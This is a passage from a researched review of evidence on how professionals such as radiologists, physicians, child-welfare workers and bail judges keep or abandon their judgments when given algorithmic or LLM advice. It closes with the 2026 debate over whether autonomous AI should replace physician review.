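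On the cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. If we take these medians at face value, a typical reader kept at most 55% of their correct unaided detections when using the tool. But among healthy women with false marks, the readers correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with the tool, so the false marks did not lead to more false alarms.

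Chen's team favours the explanation that readers can inspect and dismiss a false mark but have nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. The readers' eyes did move slightly less over the missed cancers with the tool (0.44 fixations per second) than without it (0.47). But the tool also scored each mark from 0 to 100 and displayed marks with scores as low as 10, so a low-scoring mark may have reassured readers who would otherwise have recalled the woman. Readers may also have recalled fewer women in general the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise the share of healthy women cleared.

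An expert can also keep a correct reading but change the decision that depends on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a breast-imaging simulation in which a language model gave residents estimates of cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the correct management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If the experiment had recorded only the category, the cases in that 19.4% would have counted as correct judgments kept.

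Language models can also give a full diagnosis in prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on such models that included how to evaluate their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, since superseded. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

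Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those who received flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did harm only in the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

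The trial shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice does, but it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

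In all these experiments, the expert had to notice an error in a single case. In practice, doctors can also learn from what happens to their patients, so they should lose trust over time in a system that errs systematically. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. AI labels marked 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were useless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

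The first experiment involved 105 physicians. Among the patients, 70% of those who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates, but the physicians gave 69.5 for the group labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the other.

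Following the labels made it harder for physicians to notice that the labels were wrong. Physicians treated fewer of the patients labeled low-sensitivity, so fewer of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labeled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with only about 14 of the other 30. To notice the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups and ignore the overall totals. It was also hard to judge what the drug added for the group labeled highly sensitive, since the average physician left only three of those patients untreated.

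The second experiment removed this complication. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the other group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was 0. On average, they saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to notice that both recovered equally often.

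The AI labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but they can't explain all of this error. People often credit an ineffective treatment when many patients recover anyway. In both experiments, the ratings for the highly sensitive group are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported that percentage instead of what the drug contributed.

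These results don't measure how often experts keep a correct judgment, because the physicians hadn't formed one when the first label appeared. They knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system could have been reasonable. The results are still relevant because advice that comes first can prevent a correct judgment from forming, and the patient outcomes that should expose the error may not be enough to correct it.

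### Why do the results differ so much?

The experiments differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say which difference matters.

| Experiment | Own judgment recorded first? | Source of the advice | How often it was wrong | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues | Yes | Real system | 15% of judgments | Kept 71% of contested correct diagnoses |
| Festor and colleagues | Yes | Written by the researchers | 2 of 6 cases | Stopped 83% of unsafe doses |
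| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Chosen by the researchers | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | Rated 20% to 46% correctly |
| Chen's team, in AuntMinnie | Six weeks earlier | Commercial system | 28 of 60 cases | Found 39% of missed cancers, against 71% unaided |
| Qazi and colleagues | No | ChatGPT-4o with inserted errors | 3 of 6 cases | Scored 73% overall, against 85% with correct advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | Invented labels | Labels had no value | Treated two identical groups differently |

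In most of these studies, the system made errors far more often than one a hospital would normally use. This could bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors may make participants suspicious, while doctors who rarely see an error may stop looking for them. The figures are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors give in to wrong advice in practice.

Much of the difference between the intensive-care doctors and the mammogram readers is probably due to how obvious the errors were. Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and warn that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. A wrong BI-RADS category is much harder to notice, and a radiologist who doubts it can only compare it with their own reading of the same image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder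 to check.

No experiment described here gave the same experts both obvious and subtle versions of an error. Hemmer and colleagues came closest by comparing two image classifiers. Participants kept more of the correct answers that the classifier contradicted when they used the one whose errors probably fell on easier images. But they were sorting everyday photographs, so for doctors the explanation remains an inference from comparing studies.

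Another difference is whether experts decide before seeing the machine's advice. A doctor who has already written down a dose has a decision to defend and can see when the machine's advice differs from it. But experts who decide first vary in how well they resist wrong advice, as the range of retention rates in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies shows. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students also judged X-rays before seeing the output of a weak AI system, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the system was wrong.

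None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned some experts to decide first and others to see the advice from the start, so this explanation too comes from comparing studies. Part of the apparent benefit of deciding first also comes from how the results are measured, because a retention rate excludes every case the expert would have got wrong alone, while the accuracy figures of Dratsch and colleagues include those cases.

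Trust built up beforehand is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Festor and colleagues began with only one safe case and told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients. The doctors in Festor's study had less reason to trust the system and resisted its errors better, but those errors were also more obvious.

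Direct tests of trust give little support to this explanation. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an older experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions. The order did not affect whether they accepted later suggestions. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, improved physicians' scores by showing them both ChatGPT's general accuracy and a warning signal for each case, so the effect of either alone is unknown.

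Researchers can't assign experience, but they can compare juniors and seniors on the same cases. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they may just have been better at reading those mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because its nine readers rated 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Without AI, the inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, the moderately experienced in 18 and the very experienced in 19. With the false marks, the number fell to 7 for the inexperienced and 14 for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 19 for the very experienced.

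All three groups did about equally well unaided, so better reading of these scans can't explain the difference. However, each group made only 30 readings, and other experiments show less benefit from experience. In Barrett's oesophagus, experts kept 72% of the correct diagnoses that the system contradicted and non-experts kept 71%, though the expert figure is based on only 18 cases. In the mock ward, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and juniors 79%, not a significant difference. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. When Festor and colleagues also counted those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe advice and seniors 91%. Experience seems to help most in reading images, while on a ward juniors can make up for some of their inexperience by asking someone.

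Pressure from colleagues can also lead experts to abandon a correct judgment. Festor and colleagues had the nurse challenge each doctor's decision up to three times, following a script, in one of the two unsafe cases. Two doctors, both junior, recognised the danger and stopped the unsafe dose, but accepted it after the nurse challenged them. The numbers are too small for a reliable rate.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that at least part of what researchers call automation bias is an ordinary tendency to defer to advice when uncertain, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

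Time pressure is the least tested explanation. The doctors in the mock ward had no time limit and took about five and a half minutes per patient. Qazi and colleagues gave everyone the same limit, which averaged twelve and a half minutes per case. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, lists time constraints, fatigue and long shifts among the things that could worsen automation bias, but the trial varied none of them. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment read faster as the session went on, which could reflect practice, growing trust or tiredness. None of these experiments measured how often doctors keep a correct judgment when they are interrupted and have other patients waiting, as they would on a busy ward.

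## In real use, do overrides catch the machine's errors?

Hospitals and child-protection agencies cannot plant errors in a working system to see whether anyone notices, because a wrong score could endanger a patient or a child. Researchers who study real use therefore rely on accidental errors, past records, and trials in which professionals see a score for some cases and not for others.

### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

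One such accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). In August 2016 the county began showing the workers a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when that score was wrong.

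For each child in a call, the tool estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. It converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

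After the launch, a fault in the database queries turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off, and some calls wrongly got or missed the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores.

Workers screened in 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

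The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family in the county's records. The fault affected the tool's inputs but not those records, so a worker who checked could find the history that the tool had counted as zero. Many workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that both the extra information and this experience helped, though they could not test either explanation. This kind of error was also relatively easy for a human to catch. If the tool had used the right inputs and still misjudged the family, a worker might not have spotted the mistake from the same records.

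The study's main limit is that the recalculated score is a better estimate but can still be wrong. A call's label was mistaken if its removal score should have been below 18, but the child may still have been in danger. The study therefore can't establish that workers who screened out such calls made corrective overrides, or that those who screened them in abandoned correct judgments. It also can't give a retention rate, because no one knows what the workers thought before they saw the score.

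A longer paper by the same researchers with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), reanalyzed the data and found that the fault had not affected calls at random. Calls with scores that were too low may have been riskier than even the recalculated scores suggested, so the workers may have been responding to signs of danger without suspecting the tool, though the effect on the children is the same either way.

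The results for the mistaken labels look worse in this second analysis, but there were only 41 such calls, too few to put much weight on the gap between 57% and 66%. Workers were more likely to screen in these calls than similar calls without the label, and investigators were less likely to find that the family needed services. Neither difference reached the threshold that Fogliato and colleagues had set for significance. The two papers give good evidence that workers overrode scores that were too low, and weak evidence that they resisted labels that were too high. The readers in Chen's mammogram experiment did the reverse, and were better at dismissing false marks than at noticing missing ones. One plausible reason is that the call workers could weigh a caller's account against a low score, but had to go to a supervisor to reject a label.

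### Outcomes that nobody sees

Field studies of overrides have a difficulty that laboratory experiments avoid, and bail decisions show it most clearly. Suppose software recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants until trial and jailing the other 20. The judge overrides 20 of these recommendations, jailing 10 of the 80 and releasing 10 of the 20.

Of the 10 people the judge released against the advice, three committed a new offence before trial and seven did not, so seven of these overrides were corrective and three were harmful. We can't know what the 10 people she detained against the advice would have done. Anywhere from none to all of them might have offended, so her total could be anything from 7 to 17 corrective overrides out of 20. A researcher can't estimate their behaviour from that of the 70 people released in line with the advice, because the judge presumably had some reason for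 treating the two groups differently.

This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In the Allegheny study, nobody visits a family after a call worker screens the case out. Both Allegheny papers therefore examine outcomes only for calls that workers screened in. This is a sound way to check whether those investigations were worthwhile, but it leaves out every call in which a worker overrode the mandatory label by screening the call out, so it cannot show whether those overrides were right.

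### Two randomised trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they ran a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child within two years.

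The score drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not take the new allegation into account, so the caller's report was private information in the sense used earlier. The training stressed this. The law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history should not have one if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. A high score also didn't make removal certain, since even a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of it.

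Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Access to the score changed which children the teams investigated, but they investigated about the same share overall and did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

The clearest sign comes from children who scored 20 but whom the teams decided not to investigate. The tool gave no explicit recommendation, but these decisions come closest to overrides. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the teams could not see the score, compared with 0.1 when they could. With the score, the teams apparently got better at recognising which high-risk histories did not call for a visit this time, although the difference falls just short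 of conventional significance (p = 0.07). Their discussion notes also mentioned siblings, custody and new developments in the family's situation more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that summarising the history in one number let the teams focus more on the current report.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*) ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. People can make such reports whatever the supervisor decided, but only if they notice something and call.

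Outcomes improved in both the Northampton and Colorado trials, but decisions followed the score more closely only in Northampton. Neither trial recorded what the workers thought before they saw the score, so the number of machine errors they caught is unknown. The trials do show that outcomes can improve when professionals see a score and remain free to depart from it.

### Bail judges

The evidence from courts is much less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm scores defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

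A judge may override an algorithm simply because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, so an override alone doesn't show how well she judges risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among those defendants with the rate expected if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison doesn't penalize them for weighing other legitimate factors.

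The selective-labels problem arises here because some of the people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. To estimate how they would have behaved, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everybody below a given risk score, and their cases show fairly directly how that whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone.

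On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, although this figure is imprecise (standard error 14 points). Of the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people kept in jail would have committed misconduct, little more than half the rate among those released. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it considerably.

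The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. Estimates for single judges were too noisy to rely on, so the researchers split the judges into two groups by how likely each was to beat the algorithm. Compared with the algorithm, misconduct was 1.5 points lower in the better group and 3.5 points higher in the other. Experience, gender, political party and having a law degree made no significant difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

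The difference seems to lie in how the judges used private information. The researchers built a model of each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, and then compared the real judges with the model. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves and the weaker judges underperformed theirs, so whatever they added to the common facts helped in one group and hurt in the other. Several details fit this explanation:

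- The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither says much about the risk of misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it.
- After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely moved.
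- In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

This is close to what Meehl predicted. Most of the judges found exceptions that were not there, and a few found real ones. These judges had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had a caller's account of what was happening to a child. That may explain part of the difference between the two settings, but no study has compared them directly.

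*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw the scores and recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

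| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The left-hand column shows how often human and machine disagree when the human has not seen the advice, which is rare in field research. It indicates that the judge would have disagreed with the tool more often without seeing its advice, so the 24% should not be read as a reaction against the tool.

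Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with the tool more often but did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues can conclude this despite the selective labels because the cases were randomised. Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have behaved well without it. But the two groups of cases are alike on average, so they contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond. If the judge gives a signature bond to 10 more of these people in one group than in another of equal size, the judge must have imposed needless cash bail on about 10 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the number in each.

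The trial also compared the judge with the tool on its own, and the tool did worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. This need not contradict the result of Angelova and colleagues, who hold the release rate constant and compare only how well judge and algorithm rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the recommendations as they stand, and this tool was stricter than the judge, so it could rank defendants quite well and still do worse in their comparison. The trial is also narrow. Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of it evaluated only one judge.

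*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even when judges change their behaviour, results may not improve. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain when they were about to face re-election, but the misconduct rate hardly changed.

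### Drug-safety alerts

The most frequent overrides in medicine concern prescriptions. When a doctor enters a drug order, hospital software checks it against information such as the patient's allergies, other medicines and kidney function, and displays an alert if it finds a possible problem. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert. Because the doctor enters the order before seeing the alert, there is a record of the doctor's own judgment, which is unusual outside experiments.

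Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*). A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

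Such figures do not necessarily indicate carelessness. The same review also collected expert judgments of whether the overrides were appropriate, which roughly means corrective. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies. It was at least 63% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

Doctors have to override most alerts from some systems because few are clinically relevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 alerts at one hospital and found only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher across all alerts.

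An override rate doesn't measure how good the overrides are. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, 70 of them relevant, and doctors in both override 900. In Hospital A, the doctors accept all 70 relevant alerts and 30 others. In Hospital B, they accept 100 alerts without reading them, so on average only seven of those are relevant.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
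| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Corrective overrides (101) | 900 | 837 |
| Abandoned correct judgments (100) | 30 | 93 |
| Alert corrects the doctor (011) | 70 | 7 |
| Harmful overrides (010) | 0 | 63 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 100% | 93% |
| Retention rate | 97% | 90% |
| Uptake rate | 100% | 10% |

The override rates are identical, yet Hospital B's doctors dismiss 63 warnings that they should have heeded. The share of appropriate overrides also reveals little. When so few alerts are relevant, doctors who dismissed every alert unread would score about as well as Hospital B's 93%, which might satisfy a reviewer. Only the uptake rate shows the problem, and calculating it means reviewing the alerts that doctors accepted as well as those they dismissed. The hospital study included both, with 182 accepted alerts among its 382.

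Reviewers of drug alerts avoid the selective-labels problem by judging the order against guidelines and the patient's record instead of waiting to see whether the patient comes to harm. They can therefore assess a cancelled order as easily as one that went ahead. But an override then counts as right only if the reviewers think it was. Reviewers tend to agree with each other. The systematic review reports kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. But reviewers who share the same guideline will also share its mistakes, and a doctor who had a good reason to depart from it may not have recorded that reason.

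## Would decisions be safer without the human?

Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. One response to such results is to let the machine decide alone. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a prominent argument for doing so, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* It is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and they think doctors who check its output will probably make it worse.

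### The case for autonomous AI

Emanuel and colleagues claim that AI already rivals or beats doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They also claim that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than doctors using AI.

The main evidence for the first step, as summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), comes from four studies:

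- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's system AMIE above human doctors. They approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for the doctors.
- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists managed 15.9% on 302 of them.
- A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, at lower cost. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
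- In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. Patients under standard care took more than 56.

Newer models have replaced these systems, so the first step is probably stronger now than the studies suggest. But all four studies compare AI with doctors who did not have it. They don't test whether a doctor using AI does worse than AI alone, and the case for removing the human depends on that.

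For the second step, the JAMA article relies mainly on a meta-analysis and gives two reasons to expect the same in medicine: algorithm aversion, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts, and deskilling, the loss of skill that can follow when people leave a task to a machine. Medical Economics adds a comparison with chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs. In chess, however, both players see the whole board, so the human partner has no private information to contribute.

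Two of the authors would profit if the prediction came true. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Curai still employs a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the thesis plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. Their financial interests are still a reason to give more weight to evidence the authors did not select.

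### What happens when doctors and AI work together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis independent of the JAMA authors, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat humans by 0.46 standard deviations where humans were better alone, but fell short of AI by 0.54 where AI was better alone. Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical studies show the same pattern.

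The combinations also did better than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. When Emanuel and colleagues write that humans in the loop will worsen care, they mean worse than with AI alone, and care could still be much better than it is today. The split compares different experiments, with different people and tasks, so it does not show what happens to a given team when its machine improves. Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published up to mid-2023, before most of the trials of doctors with chatbots.

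A later meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, by Liu and colleagues, similarly found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI did not beat AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the review, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how people and machines share the work.

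Stanford-led researchers ran two of the best-known chatbot trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, but they scored barely higher than the others. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. In the second trial (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, with the details revealed in stages. Doctors who could use the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested 20 internists on published diagnostic puzzles with a Google model, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the ten listed as most likely.

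| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first row, which looks like the best support for removing the human, the researchers gave GPT-4 each complete case with a carefully prepared prompt, while the doctors decided for themselves what to ask it. The 16-point gap between the assisted doctors and GPT-4 therefore reflects good advice that the doctors never obtained, as well as any that they rejected. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and AI to diagnose together, similarly suggests that poor collaboration may be a key factor limiting the use of AI in diagnosis.

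Other results are less clear or point the other way. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success for assisted physicians were 1.24 times those of AI alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44. That range is compatible with the doctors making the AI's performance much worse or much better. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports a clear advantage for combining the two. Thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. Drafts that AI wrote and physicians revised scored 4 or higher an estimated 85% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

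### The replies from doctors

Two months before the JAMA article, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. In Owens's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. A framework that the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in the same week makes physicians responsible for decisions that fit a patient's goals and circumstances, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, go further in accepting the technology's strengths but still argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment however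 accurate AI becomes.

These replies are strongest where a decision depends on what the patient wants, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't settle that. They are weaker for tasks with a correct answer. If a doctor's review makes a diagnosis less accurate, the patient gets a worse diagnosis so that a doctor can be held accountable for it. A hospital could instead hold someone responsible for the system as a whole.

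According to TecnoAndroid, Whyte also objected that many of the studies were simulations, that assessors were not always blind to who had produced an answer, and that some of the studies did not support the thesis. Emanuel accepts part of this. He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, which he attributed to the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

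Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in the essay *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed that AI will often outperform doctors who have the same curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But he warned against what he calls the doorman fallacy. Someone who thinks a doorman only opens doors will expect an automatic door to replace him, and will overlook the parcels he accepts and the complaints he listens to. Doctors likewise do more than diagnose and choose treatments. For example, they explain bad prognoses.

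Wachter also doubted that patients would give AI the facts it needs, since they often don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which language models given the full text of each case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models to assess the same cases named one less than 35% of the time.

In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. In one case the patient had the worst headache of their life, but the participant told the chatbot only about a bad headache. A real patient, they argue, would have said how bad it was. They also cite AMIE's superior history-taking. Neither point fully answers Wachter. A patient in pain will mention the pain but may leave out an old prescription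 that seems irrelevant, and AMIE interviewed actors, who had a prepared case to draw on.

Better evidence for removing the human comes from a study by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided on treatment. Expert reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions. This partly answers the objection that AI does well only on curated facts. However, nobody recorded whether the physicians had looked at the AI's recommendations, so the study cannot show that they rejected good advice. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI.

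Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer the doorman comparison by saying that doormen don't kill people, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That is a fair objection to keeping doctors involved in a decision merely because they are useful elsewhere. A doctor or nurse could keep the other duties even if the machine made the diagnosis.

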